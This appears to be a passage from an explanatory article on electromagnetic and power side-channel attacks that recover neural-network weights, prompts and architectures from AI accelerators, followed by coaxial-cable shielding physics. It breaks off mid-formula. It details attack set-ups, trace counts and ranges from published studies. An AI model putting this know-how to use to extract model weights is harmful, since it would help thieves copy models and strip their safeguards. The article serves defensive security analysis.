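# Electromagnetic shielding against the leakage of model weights from AI accelerators: lessons from coaxial cable and TEMPEST

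## How a running chip gives away the data it handles

Electromagnetic shielding uses conducting material, such as a metal box or the outer braid of a cable, to keep electric and magnetic fields on one side of a boundary. Engineers mostly use it to stop machines from interfering with one another, and governments also use it for secrecy. A computer's power draw and the fields around it vary with the data it handles, and someone who records them can sometimes recover the data. Security researchers call such a measurable by-product a physical side channel. A compromising emanation is an unintended signal from equipment that would reveal the information inside to anyone who intercepted it, and TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for the study and control of these signals.

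For decades the targets were cipher machines, computer screens and bank cards. Researchers have since turned to the chips that run neural networks. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) lists microcontrollers, reconfigurable chips and graphics processors among the hardware that had already leaked parts of a model.

### What an accelerator computes and holds

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes from a particular input. A unit with weights 0.5 and −2 that receives the activations 3 and 1 computes 0.5 × 3 + (−2) × 1 = −0.5 and passes the result on, usually after applying one more simple function. Units are arranged in layers, and the number, type and size of the layers make up the architecture. Because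 all the units in a layer do the same kind of sum, the layer's work is mainly multiplying one matrix by another.

An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), that does this matrix arithmetic quickly. The TPU uses a grid of small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, an older version, the v3, has two grids of 128 by 128, or 32,768 circuits working at once. The weights are stored in fast memory beside the grid and stream into it as the computation needs them. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online engineering guide How To Scale Your Model, calculates the reading time for a model of 200 billion weights spread over 32 chips. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 400 gigabytes, or 12.5 per chip, and each chip can read its share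 in about 10 milliseconds. Every step of text generation requires reading all the weights, so the whole model can pass through the hardware up to a hundred times a second.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or on the way to the chip, but today's accelerators have to decrypt them to compute with them. For this reason, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, ask for tamper protection around the compute cores and the accelerator's memory. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest level on a scale for protecting model weights that the research institute RAND published in 2024, and it means a defence that could plausibly hold against the most capable states. The draft standard assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion, and it lists side channels among the possible routes of attack. Current practice falls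 well short of SL5. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

Most of the concern is about the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that they are the product of everything a developer has spent on data, staff and computing. They also contain many of a model's safeguards, so a thief could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted copy. A partial theft may be enough, because many companies start from a public model and train only a small set of additional weights. Horvath and colleagues note that an attacker then has to recover only that set.

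Activations are worth protecting because they derive from whatever the user typed or uploaded, which may be a medical scan or a private letter. The architecture is the least sensitive, and for openly published models it is already public. For a closed model, it shows an attacker how the model is built, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes it as a starting point for further attacks.

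### From switching bits to fields

A chip represents every number as bits, and each bit as a voltage that is either high or low. To raise a wire from low to high, the chip fills it with charge from the power supply, and to lower it again the chip drains that charge to ground. In CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all modern chips, current ideally flows only at these changes. The textbook formula for the average power is

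P = αCV²f,

where C is the electrical capacity of the wires and transistors, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the fraction of the wires that charge up in an average clock cycle. The design of the chip largely fixes C, V and f. The value of α depends on the data. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, give the example of adding the bytes A7 and B9, which may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00. Written out in binary, A7 and B9 contain ten ones between them and the other pair contains a single one.

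Current has to return to where it came from. It runs from a voltage regulator on the circuit board into the chip, through the switching transistors and back through the ground connection, and any such loop surrounds itself with a magnetic field. Close to a small loop, along its axis, the field is roughly

B = μ₀IA / 2πr³,

with I the current, A the area of the loop, r the distance and μ₀ a constant of nature. A current of one ampere around a loop of one square centimetre gives about 20 nanotesla at 10 centimetres, which is less than a thousandth of the Earth's own field. But the Earth's field is steady, and this one changes with every clock cycle. The currents in an accelerator are also large: a chip that uses 800 watts at 0.8 volts takes in 1,000 amperes, though spread over many small loops whose fields partly cancel.

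In *The EM Side–Channel(s)*, Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues call the fields from these working currents "direct emanations". Because the currents come in short bursts with sharp edges, the energy spreads over a wide range of frequencies. They also found a less obvious kind of leak, which they call "unintentional emanations". Components on a crowded chip slightly affect their neighbours, so data can make a strong regular signal a little stronger or weaker, as speech does to an AM radio station's carrier wave. The usual carrier is the chip's clock signal, which times its operations. Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, count such signals among the strongest and farthest-travelling that computers produce.

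In *Side Channels*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson recalls learning to program in 1972 on an IBM 1401 with a 1.5 MHz clock. A radio in the machine room tuned to that frequency gave a loud whistle that changed with the data, and some people used the whistle to debug their programs.

### How the pattern travels

Leakage is called radiated when it travels through space as a field, and conducted when it travels along a wire, a pipe or any other conductor attached to the equipment. Each often turns into the other. The wires inside a chip are too short to be good antennas at most of the frequencies in question, but a metre of cable is a quarter of a wavelength at 75 MHz and radiates well when current flows the same way along all its conductors and returns by some other path. Engineers call this common-mode current. Conversely, mains wiring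 can pick up a computer's radio signals and carry them into nearby buildings, as Anderson describes in *Side Channels*.

Engineers compare the strengths of such signals in decibels (dB), a logarithmic ratio. Ten decibels is a factor of 10 in power. Power is proportional to the square of field strength, so 20 dB is a factor of 100 in power and 10 in field strength, and 60 dB is a factor of a million in power and 1,000 in field strength. Successive losses in decibels add up, so if a wall weakens a signal by 20 dB and distance weakens it by another 40 dB, the total loss is 60 dB.

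How quickly a chip's emissions weaken with distance depends on whether the observer is in the near field or the far field. In the near field, close to the source, the magnetic field of a small loop falls with the cube of distance, so moving from 1 centimetre to 10 weakens it by a factor of 1,000, or 60 dB. In the far field, the emissions spread as radio waves and their strength falls only in proportion to distance, so moving from 10 metres to 100 reduces it by 20 dB.

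The boundary between near field and far field is gradual, and sources place it differently. For an emitter much smaller than a wavelength, textbooks put it at about a sixth of a wavelength, which is 48 centimetres at 100 MHz and 5 centimetres at 1 GHz. Agrawal and colleagues use one full wavelength. Horvath and colleagues use R = 2D²/λ, where R is the distance to the boundary, D the emitter's largest dimension and λ the wavelength. This formula suits emitters that are not small, and for a graphics card 30 centimetres long it gives 60 centimetres at 1 GHz. Under the first two rules, the boundary moves closer to the chip as the frequency rises, so an observer at a fixed distance can be in the near field at low frequencies and in the far field at high ones. Under the third, the boundary moves farther away as the frequency rises.

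### Finding a small signal in a large one

A trace is one recording of power or field strength taken while a device runs. Most of what it contains is useless to an attacker. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the data-dependent signal divided by the power of everything else in the recording. Kocher and colleagues published figures for a smartcard, a plastic card with a small chip in it. At one moment in an encryption, the average power reading was 116.9 units when a certain bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, while single readings scattered by about 10 units either way. These figures give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.06, or −12 dB. An attacker can learn almost nothing about the bit from one reading. But random scatter in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so averaging 100 readings reduces it to about 1 unit, which makes the 5-unit gap easy to see.

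An accelerator is much noisier. If the 32,768 circuits of the TPU v3 all switched independently and equally, the signal from any one of them would be about 45 dB weaker than the combined signal of the rest. The real gap is likely to be smaller, which helps the attacker, because neighbouring circuits share weights or activations and their signals partly reinforce each other.

Noise of this kind limits attackers as it did against encryption chips, and they overcome it with the same method. Suppose a chip combines a secret with data the attacker knows. The attacker guesses a small piece of the secret and uses the guess to predict which recordings should be slightly higher than others. If the guess is right, the predictions agree slightly with the recordings, whereas any apparent agreement from a wrong guess fades towards zero as more recordings are compared. This method, called correlation analysis,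 is powerful because it tests a secret in pieces instead of all at once.

Pay-TV hackers and some government agencies apparently knew by the early 1990s that a smartcard's current revealed a lot about its computations, according to *Emission Security*, a chapter in the previous edition of Anderson's book. A method of exploiting this became public in June 1998, when Kocher announced in *Differential Power Analysis* (1998) that every smartcard tested was vulnerable. The full paper followed in 1999.

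Neural networks suit the method in one respect, because they use the same weights repeatedly, as *Guess My Weight* (2026) observes. A cipher's designer can change the key so often that no attacker collects enough recordings of any one key, but nobody can replace a large model's weights between queries. But the attacker has far more data to recover from a model. A common cipher key is 16 bytes long, while the model in the TPU example is 400 billion bytes. The attacker must usually know the inputs as well.

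A shield around the chip weakens both the leaking signal and the noise from the chip's other circuits. As long as these circuits are the main source of noise in the recording, the signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes. The ratio starts to fall when the shield weakens the signal to near the level of noise from outside, such as radio stations, other equipment or the attacker's own receiver. From then on, each further 20 dB of shielding divides the ratio by 100, and the attacker needs about 100 times as many recordings. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun accept that aggressive shielding can make an attack infeasible in practice, though it significantly increases cost and size. They add that shielding generally cannot reduce the signal to zero, so an attacker with unlimited recordings would still succeed.

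### Where the observer stands

Four positions cover the cases that matter for an accelerator in a building.

An observer touching the chip, or within a few millimetres of it, has no cabinet or shielded room in the way. The near field is strongest there, and the observer can choose which region of the chip to measure. Agrawal and colleagues contrast these many local views with a measurement of the power supply, which gives a single total. Anyone who owns a camera or a drone can get this close to its chip, but in a datacentre it takes a dishonest technician, an intruder, or someone who tampered with the hardware before delivery.

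Inside the rack or room, at distances from some centimetres to several metres, the local detail is lost and the fields of many machines overlap. However, Horvath and colleagues detected leakage from a single graphics card 100 centimetres away, through glass. The observer could be a recording device inside a neighbouring server. A shielded room does not protect against such a device, because it and the chip are both inside the shielding, but a shielded rack may.

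An observer can pick up conducted leakage from the power feed a long way off, perhaps in another building on the same supply. This leakage contains less detail because the feed carries the combined current of everything connected to it, and the regulators and capacitors between the mains and the chip smooth out the fastest variations. A metal wall does not reduce this leakage unless the power line also passes through a filter where it crosses the wall.

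Outside the wall, a receiver picks up only emissions weakened by distance, building materials and any shielding, mixed with signals from every other radio source in the area. Shielding was first developed against eavesdropping from this position, and it is most effective there.

### Leaks that metal does not touch

Other side channels do not need an electromagnetic field. The time a computation takes can depend on secret data, and a remote user can measure it over an ordinary network connection. When programs share a processor, one can reveal information about another through the caches, small fast memories whose limited space they share. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 let one program read another's secrets through side effects of the processor running instructions ahead of time. Power measurements made by software can also bypass a shield. Mohammadi and colleagues cite attacks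 on rented reconfigurable chips in the cloud in which the attacker measured power variations remotely, without a probe.

An intruder who gets into the network can copy the file of weights without needing recordings or statistics. A rival can copy some of what a model can do without breaking in at all, through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers that an existing one sells to its customers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI say China-based companies are doing this to American frontier models.

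## What has been recovered from neural-network hardware

Researchers have recovered individual weights from small chips at close range, single words from a language model on a hobbyist computer, and the architecture of models running several metres away. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published attack that had recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from a device of this kind. Three of them, Péter Horvath, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom, had also published the leading attacks on graphics processors, so they had little reason to play down the threat.

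### Weights, from the surface of the chip

In 2019 Batina and three colleagues published CSI-NN, an attack that recovered both the architecture and the weights of neural networks from the electromagnetic field of a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind used in household appliances. Brosch, Probst and colleagues point out in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) that CSI-NN and most later work dealt with hardware that does its multiplications one after another or a few at a time. The signals from each multiplication are then largely separate in the recording. An accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, and for several years it was unclear whether anyone could recover a single weight from the combined signal.

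*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) showed that weights can be recovered from a small graphics processor. Its targets were the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia boards that companies build into robots, cameras and drones. The boards ran a variant of EfficientNet-B0, a standard image-recognition network, at clock speeds of 920 and 625 MHz, compared with 20 and 84 MHz for the microcontrollers in CSI-NN. On the Jetson Nano, the team recovered 9,564 parameters (weights and the constants a network adds to its sums) from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 from the first layer, using up to 3 million.

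Horvath and colleagues assume an attacker who has the device on a workbench, knows the architecture and the inputs, and owns an identical board to practise on. They removed the heatsink to reach the chip. Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano, and the computation then took about six minutes per weight. At that speed, 9,564 parameters need 40 days on one machine and a million would need 11 years, although the work divides easily among many machines. They consider recovering a complete model beyond their own computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or a state.

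The experiment differed from the theft of a real model in two ways. The weights were random numbers rather than trained values. The search for each weight also used the true values of the earlier ones, as Qaiss and colleagues report, so a mistake early in a layer could not spoil the rest, as it could for a thief who has only estimates of the earlier weights.

Large models do most of their arithmetic in a different kind of circuit, which Nvidia calls a Tensor Core. It multiplies two small matrices in a single instruction, much as the grid in a TPU does on a larger scale. In *Kraken*, published in March 2026, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores of the Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They give the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. BarraCUDA also averaged 300,000 traces on the same board,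 but on simpler circuits with a slower clock, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Combining several uses of the same weight within one run of the network gave a clearer gain, reducing the number of traces to about 10,000 for one weight in the first layer.

These results depend on the attacker choosing the inputs. The researchers fed the network mostly zeros, so each result they observed depended on a single unknown weight with 256 possible values. With ordinary inputs, each result would depend on four weights, and the attacker would have to test about 4.3 billion combinations for each group of four. The method does not work against a language model, because the model first replaces each word with a fixed list of numbers that the attacker cannot set.

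An attacker who profiles the hardware beforehand needs far fewer traces for the attack itself. *Guess My Weight*, from October 2026, describes a power-measurement attack in which the researchers first recorded 50,000 traces from a board running networks with known weights, then used them to build a statistical profile of how the board leaks. With this profile, they recovered an unknown weight in 99 per cent of trials using 171 traces, and in every trial using 263. They recovered all 32 bits of the weight exactly, whereas several earlier attacks on such numbers recovered only an approximation.

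The target was easy, though, a single weight out of 67 in a network with layers of seven, five, four and three units, running on a 7.37 MHz microcontroller. The chip took many clock cycles to do each multiplication in software, whereas a circuit in an accelerator can finish one in a single cycle. The researchers also made their profile on the same physical board they later attacked. Two boards of the same model never leak in quite the same way, and the researchers left for later work both deeper layers and whether a profile made on one board works on another.

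### Words and prompts

Activations, unlike weights, change with every input, so an attacker trying to recover what a user typed may get only one recording and almost has to rely on a profile made beforehand.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with about a billion weights. The model ran on the ordinary processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, without an accelerator. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, Llama 3.2 1B condenses the text so far into 2,048 activations, then uses them to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The researchers recorded this scoring step with a sensor placed against the circuit board.

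The researchers first trained a classifier on about 85,000 recordings of 50 words related to health and privacy. It was 97.2 per cent accurate at identifying, from a single new recording, which of the 50 words the model was writing. To avoid choosing from a fixed list, they then estimated the 2,048 activations and used the model's public weights to convert them into a word. For the 50 words used in training, the correct token ranked first in the entire vocabulary 94.3 per cent of the time.

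The results were much weaker for words that the profile did not include. The version of the attack that did best overall never ranked the correct token in the top five. It ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67 per cent of cases, and the median rank was 54. Narrowing 128,256 tokens to 100 does not give the attacker a readable sentence, but it reveals a good deal about the topic of a conversation, which may be damaging enough. When the researchers tested the multiple-choice classifier on medical words from outside its list, it often picked a medical word from the list with high confidence, so an eavesdropper would learn that the user was asking about health.

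Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the user's prompt from the activations, and recovered its key word in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 tests. But every prompt was an instruction to say "hello" and one other word, so that word was nearly all there was to recover. The researchers also held the processor at a fixed speed and aligned their recordings using a signal from the device. A real attacker would have neither advantage, and would have to cope with changes in the signal between sessions. The researchers did not test graphics processors, which they expect to be harder to attack because of their higher clock speeds and parallel processing.

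### Architecture, from across the room

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026) reports the longest-range result. Its attack, ModelSpy, recovers a model's architecture but does not attempt to recover the weights. Each type of layer reads and writes the graphics card's memory in its own rhythm, which makes the card's strong, regular signals rise and fall slightly. A layer typically runs for milliseconds, while a single multiplication takes about a nanosecond, so the signal can reveal the architecture even though it is far too blurred to reveal any single weight.

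The researchers tested ModelSpy on five consumer graphics cards from Nvidia's GeForce RTX 30 and 40 series, using 260 models that were new to the attack. From a metre away, ModelSpy assigned 97.6 per cent of each recording to the right type of layer and got 94.0 per cent of the layers' settings, such as filter size, right. It needed only one recording of one run, lasting 0.12 seconds on average. The researchers compared it with what they considered the best earlier attack on unfamiliar architectures, which had needed a sensor within millimetres of the graphics card's power cable.

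The researchers tested longer distances with one of the cards, the RTX 3060 Ti. Accuracy on layer types was still above 86 per cent at 5 metres but fell to 42.3 per cent at 7, and they put the working range at 6 metres. In a preliminary trial, a larger antenna extended the range beyond 10 metres. An ordinary office wall offers almost no protection against this attack. With wood, glass or concrete in the way, the attack still identified about 96 per cent of layer types, against 97.1 per cent in the open, and concrete lowered the accuracy on settings only from 88.4 to 85.7 per cent.

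The 97.6 per cent is a share of recording time, and long layers take up most of that time. ModelSpy did less well when scored by layers. Correcting the recovered sequence of layers would require inserting, deleting or changing a number of entries equal to 14 per cent of the sequence on average, and 20 per cent for ResNet-101, a deep image network. The attack also has to be trained on a card much like the victim's. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of cards and tested it on the other, average accuracy on layer types dropped to 70.5 per cent. It does not recognise layer types missing from its training data.

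A stolen architecture can help an attacker even without the weights. A common attack on image classifiers alters a picture slightly so that the model mislabels it. Attackers who cannot see inside the target usually prepare these pictures on a substitute model. On one standard set of images, pictures prepared on a substitute with the architecture ModelSpy reconstructed fooled the target about 23 percentage points more often than pictures prepared on a mixture of common architectures. The attackers still had to train the substitute themselves, because the signals captured through the wall did not reveal the target's weights.

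Only *Kraken* looked for weights at such distances. Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and recorded its electromagnetic emissions from 100 centimetres away through a pane of glass. They collected 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in all, and averaged the traces for each input. They looked for a single weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer, taking the seven weights before it as known. Among 5,106 possible values, the true one ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

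By chance it would have landed around 2,500th place, so the signal is real, though tiny. The experiment targeted three weights out of more than a billion, with seven neighbouring weights already known in each case, and identified one. A million traces taken at 25 centimetres without the glass gave a better result than the 2 million taken at a metre. The paper describes the test as proof that the leakage exists and says that exploiting it is not yet practical. The researchers could easily see coarser facts from the same range of distances, such as how many tokens the model had generated. According to the paper, metal shielding would solve the problem in the far field but is harder to use against someone with free access to the device.

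Whether a receiver one metre away is in the far field depends on which part of the card radiates. The paper puts the far-field boundary at about 1 centimetre by treating the 2.5-centimetre-wide silicon chip as the emitter, but acknowledges that the emitter may be something else. If the whole 30-centimetre card acts as the antenna, the same formula puts the boundary at about 1.5 metres for the card's clock frequency, and the receiver was within that distance. The signal could then weaken with distance differently than the paper's far-field label suggests, which matters when extrapolating from one metre to ten.

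### Why a network is harder to steal than a cipher key

Most of these attacks borrow their method from attacks on encryption and stop after a layer or two. To test how far the method could go with perfect measurements, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an observer who knows the architecture and sees, without noise, exactly how many bits change each time the chip updates a running total. The observer recovers the weights one by one and uses each recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next. The table gives the number of traces this observer needed. For the networks, a copy counts as working if it classifies images as accurately as the original.

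| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher (full key) | 1 | 16 bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | about 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, an image network | 11 | about 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, an image network | 21 | about 11 million weights | more than 200,000 |

Depth makes recovery much harder, while the number of weights hardly matters. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. ResNet-18 has nearly the same number of weights as VGG-11, but the observer failed on it even with 200,000 traces, and the computation for that attempt cost more than $5,000. Both networks are shallow compared with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that has 96 layers.

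One reason is that data becomes less varied as it moves through a network. A cipher scrambles its input until it looks random, so the numbers at every stage vary from one recording to the next. A classifier instead discards whatever does not help to tell its few labels apart, so photographs of two different cats become more and more alike. Many activations also become zero, because ReLU, the usual function between layers, replaces every negative number with zero. Correlation analysis needs recordings that differ, so if a weight is multiplied by the same activation in nearly every recording, wrong guesses fit as well as the right one.

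The choice of inputs affects the number of errors. Attacks on ciphers normally use random inputs, and several attacks on networks have done the same. In the simulation, random pictures produced more errors than real photographs in nearly every layer, and many more in the deep ones. When Qaiss and colleagues replaced the trained weights of the small network with random ones, the observer got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, because the numbers inside the network either grew too large to store or shrank towards zero. Results from a network with random weights are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on the deeper layers of a trained one.

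The other reason is rounding. Neural networks often compute with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 0.001 between 1 and 2 to about 0.008 between 8 and 16. If a running total is 8 and the next activation is 1, a weight of 0.1000 and a weight of 0.1001 both bring the total to 8.1016 after rounding. The same bits change in both cases, so the two weights leave identical traces, and even a perfect instrument could not distinguish them using this input.

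Such coincidences become more common as a sum grows. For the second weight in a sum, about half of all inputs do not distinguish the true value from a neighbouring one, and for the last weights in a long sum, nearly all inputs do not. When the total is several thousand times larger than the next product, adding the product does not change the total. Ciphers do not have this weakness, because changing one bit of the key changes much of the result. The simulated observer still had some weights of the eight-layer network wrong after 150,000 traces.

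### Why a rough copy is enough

The table counts working copies rather than exact ones because a thief seldom needs an exact copy. Unlike a cipher key, which is useless with one wrong bit, a network may perform just as well with many slightly wrong weights. This is partly due to rounding, which also makes the weights hard to read. If rounding hides the difference between two values from the attacker, that difference often has no effect on the rest of the network either. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step, the running total of the sum it belonged to matched the original within a few additions more than 80 per cent of the time. ReLU removes further errors because it turns every negative number into zero, whether or not the number was right.

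An attacker cannot recover weights that in practice multiply only zeros, but those weights have no effect on the output. The copy of VGG-11 had many wrong weights in its second-to-last layer and still matched the original's accuracy of 92.78 per cent.

An attacker does not need to recover every layer. Qaiss and colleagues found that keeping the recovered early layers and training the rest takes substantially less training data than training the whole model from scratch. The attacker can also tell where to stop, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others once the attack begins to fail. A proof that nobody can extract the complete model would therefore not be enough to show that the model is secure.

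### What noise adds

All of these figures assume a perfect measurement. A small amount of random noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000. Twice as much noise raised it to about 400,000, and with four times as much, even 800,000 traces were not enough.

Real noise is far greater. Qaiss and colleagues estimated it by simulating BarraCUDA's experiment and adjusting the noise until their attack did about as well as the real one had. This gave a noise standard deviation of 850 units, where one unit is the effect of a single bit changing. If the 16 bits of a number change at random, their combined effect has a standard deviation of about 2 units, so the signal-to-noise ratio is around −53 dB, compared with −12 dB for the smartcard reading described earlier.

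At this noise level, an attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 used realistic pictures and left the attacker's earlier mistakes uncorrected. With 12.24 million traces, it recovered 33.9 per cent of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74 per cent of those in the second. The same number of traces had recovered 86 and 76 per cent when the simulation copied BarraCUDA's conditions, which used random weights and gave the attacker the true earlier values. Much of BarraCUDA's apparent success therefore came from its set-up.

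A better attack may still be possible, because the simulation tests only one method. That method takes a single use of each weight from every run, while *Kraken* improves its results by adding several uses together. It also does not use a profile recorded in advance, which helped greatly in *Guess My Weight*. The simulation covers only floating-point arithmetic, and Qaiss and colleagues accept that models computing with whole numbers may be easier targets. Many companies convert their models to 8-bit whole numbers to save memory and time. Still, the ideal observer could not get through 21 layers, even though it was given more than any real observer will ever have. The researchers conclude that better instruments and more traces are unlikely to be enough, and that practical theft of a full model requires new techniques.

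### What parallel arithmetic does to the signal

The simulated observer could look at each running total separately. In an accelerator, many totals change at once, and an instrument that measures the whole chip records only their sum. Brosch and colleagues examined a simple case, a row of multipliers that receive the same activation at the same time, each with its own weight. They measured how well the correct weight stood out as the row grew longer.

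In a noise-free simulation, the correct value matched the recordings best with up to about 15 multipliers, but with more than that, some wrong value matched better. The researchers then built the circuit on a reconfigurable chip, slowed it to 1 MHz to make the measurement easier, and took 100,000 traces. The attack on the chip failed with eight or more multipliers.

More recordings would not necessarily help here, because averaging reduces ordinary noise but not the signals from neighbouring multipliers. Those multipliers respond to the same activation that the attacker uses to make predictions, so their signals follow a pattern of their own, which can look like the pattern of a wrong weight. The authors calculate that an attack on such hardware needs an average signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0.045, or about −13 dB. That figure cannot apply to every kind of noise, because BarraCUDA recovered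 weights at about −53 dB.

Neighbouring circuits blur each other's signals when they apply different weights to the same activation. But when they apply the same weight to many activations, their signals all depend on one unknown number, so the attacker can add the signals together, as *Kraken* does. Matrix-multiplication hardware does both at once, so how much its parallelism protects the weights depends on the layout of the particular chip.

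Parallel hardware does force the attacker to measure close to the chip. Brosch and colleagues conclude that hardware with more than 15 of these multipliers requires a local measurement that covers no more than 15 of them. A chip of the older TPU v3 has 65,536 such circuits, split evenly between two cores. That is more than 4,000 times the limit, so this method would not work on a recording of the entire chip's power. Even near the surface, parallel hardware has limited what attackers recover. According to Brosch and colleagues, an earlier attack by Gongye and colleagues on a highly parallel accelerator built from a reconfigurable chip revealed the architecture, but yielded weights only from filters with a single input and output channel, which is a rare and simple case.

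A model's architecture can be recovered from farther away than its individual weights, largely because the architecture affects the combined emissions of the whole chip, which can be detected in the next room. Individual weights mainly affect local differences in emissions across the chip, which blur together within a few centimetres.

### Datacentre accelerators

None of these studies measured a datacentre accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 or B200, or a full-size TPU. The largest chip they measured was Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip. *BarraCUDA* discusses datacentre chips only in principle. Its authors expect the method to extend to them but to be more expensive, because an attacker might have to record many of an Nvidia chip's repeated blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, at once. The Jetson Nano has one such block, the Orin Nano has eight, and the server version of the H100 has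 132.

Cooling is another obstacle, because reaching the chip's surface means removing its heatsink. Horvath and colleagues chose to leave the heatsink on the RTX 4090 because without it the card could overheat, shut down or be damaged. A datacentre accelerator can produce about twice as much heat. Large language models also run on many chips at once, each handling some of the layers or part of each matrix. Xiao and colleagues leave such systems to future work, though they think several antennas might separate the chips' signals.

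A busy datacentre would at least supply traces quickly. At 100 passes through the model per second, the upper limit in the earlier TPU example, a chip completes 12 million passes in 34 hours, more than BarraCUDA collected in six days. But the attacker has to know the inputs for each pass, and a commercial service processes requests from many users together. In *Kraken*'s tests for leakage from the RTX 4090, the card processed 32 or 128 copies of the same input.

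## How a coaxial cable confines its field

The attacks that used an electromagnetic sensor all depended on fields spreading beyond the circuit that produced them. A coaxial cable can carry currents at the same frequencies with almost no field outside it. The cable has a central wire surrounded by insulation, then a conducting tube or braid called the shield, and usually a plastic jacket. Current flows out along the wire and returns along the shield.

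### Two currents on one axis

According to Ampère's law, the magnetic field added up along any closed path is proportional to the total current passing through that path. Take a circle of radius r around the cable's axis. The cable looks the same from every side, so the field is equally strong all the way round the circle, and the law becomes

B × 2πr = μ₀ × (current inside the circle).

A circle of radius r drawn in the insulation encloses only the wire's current I, so the magnetic field there is μ₀I/2πr. A circle outside the shield encloses both the wire's current and an equal current returning through the shield, so the total current is zero and so is the field, at any distance. A single straight wire without a shield, carrying one ampere, produces 2 microtesla at 10 centimetres. Two parallel wires 2 millimetres apart, carrying one ampere in opposite directions, produce about 40 nanotesla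 at the same distance.

The fields cancel outside the cable only if all the current returns along the shield and spreads evenly around the axis. A copper tube around a wire does not reduce the wire's steady magnetic field if the current returns elsewhere, because a circle outside the tube still encloses a net current I. If all the current returns through the tube but the wire is 0.1 millimetres off centre, a steady current of one ampere produces a field of about 2 nanotesla at 10 centimetres.

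Gauss's law gives the same result for the electric field. The total field passing out through any closed surface is proportional to the charge inside. Charge on the wire draws an equal and opposite charge to the inner surface of the shield, so a surface around the whole cable contains no net charge, and there is no field outside.

Electric fields are much easier to block than magnetic ones. Sergei Schelkunoff of Bell Labs calculated the difference in *The Electromagnetic Theory of Coaxial Transmission Lines and Cylindrical Shields* (1934). At 100 kHz and 1 centimetre from the source, reflection at a copper shield weakens the electric field by about 220 dB. For the magnetic field of a pair of wires, the values in his tables give only about 25 dB. The main difficulty in confining a signal is therefore controlling its currents and the magnetic fields around them.

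### From telephone lines to television

Telephone wires that run side by side pick up one another's signals. In 1880 the British engineer Oliver Heaviside patented a way to prevent this by putting one conductor of the circuit inside the other and insulating both. He claimed in the patent that this gave "perfect protection" from outside interference in all circumstances (quoted in Waveform's *Oliver Heaviside and the coaxial cable*, 2016). Others had thought of the concentric cable before him, according to Mayne's *Heaviside's communication cable designs* (1977).

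National MagLab's *coaxial cable 1929* instead credits the invention to Lloyd Espenschied and Herman Affel of the American telephone company AT&T. Their patent, *Concentric conducting system*, filed in May 1929 and granted in December 1931, used the old arrangement to carry a wider band of frequencies. Telephone lines on poles then carried frequencies up to about 30 kHz, while the patent describes a cable for a band about 1 MHz wide, enough for television or many telephone calls. It specifies that the outer tube is the return conductor and "not a mere shield", which is in effect the condition that Ampère's law sets for confining the field.

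Espenschied and Affel also calculated that interference between neighbouring cables would fall as the frequency rose, and would be 100 dB down at 5.5 kHz. Interference between ordinary wires rises with frequency, because faster-changing fields induce larger voltages. The shield reverses this trend because high-frequency currents flow near the surface of a metal.

### Skin depth

When a changing magnetic field enters a metal, it induces currents whose own field opposes it, so the field weakens with depth. The skin depth δ is the depth at which the field and the current have fallen to about 37 per cent of their strength at the surface:

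δ = √(ρ / πfμ),

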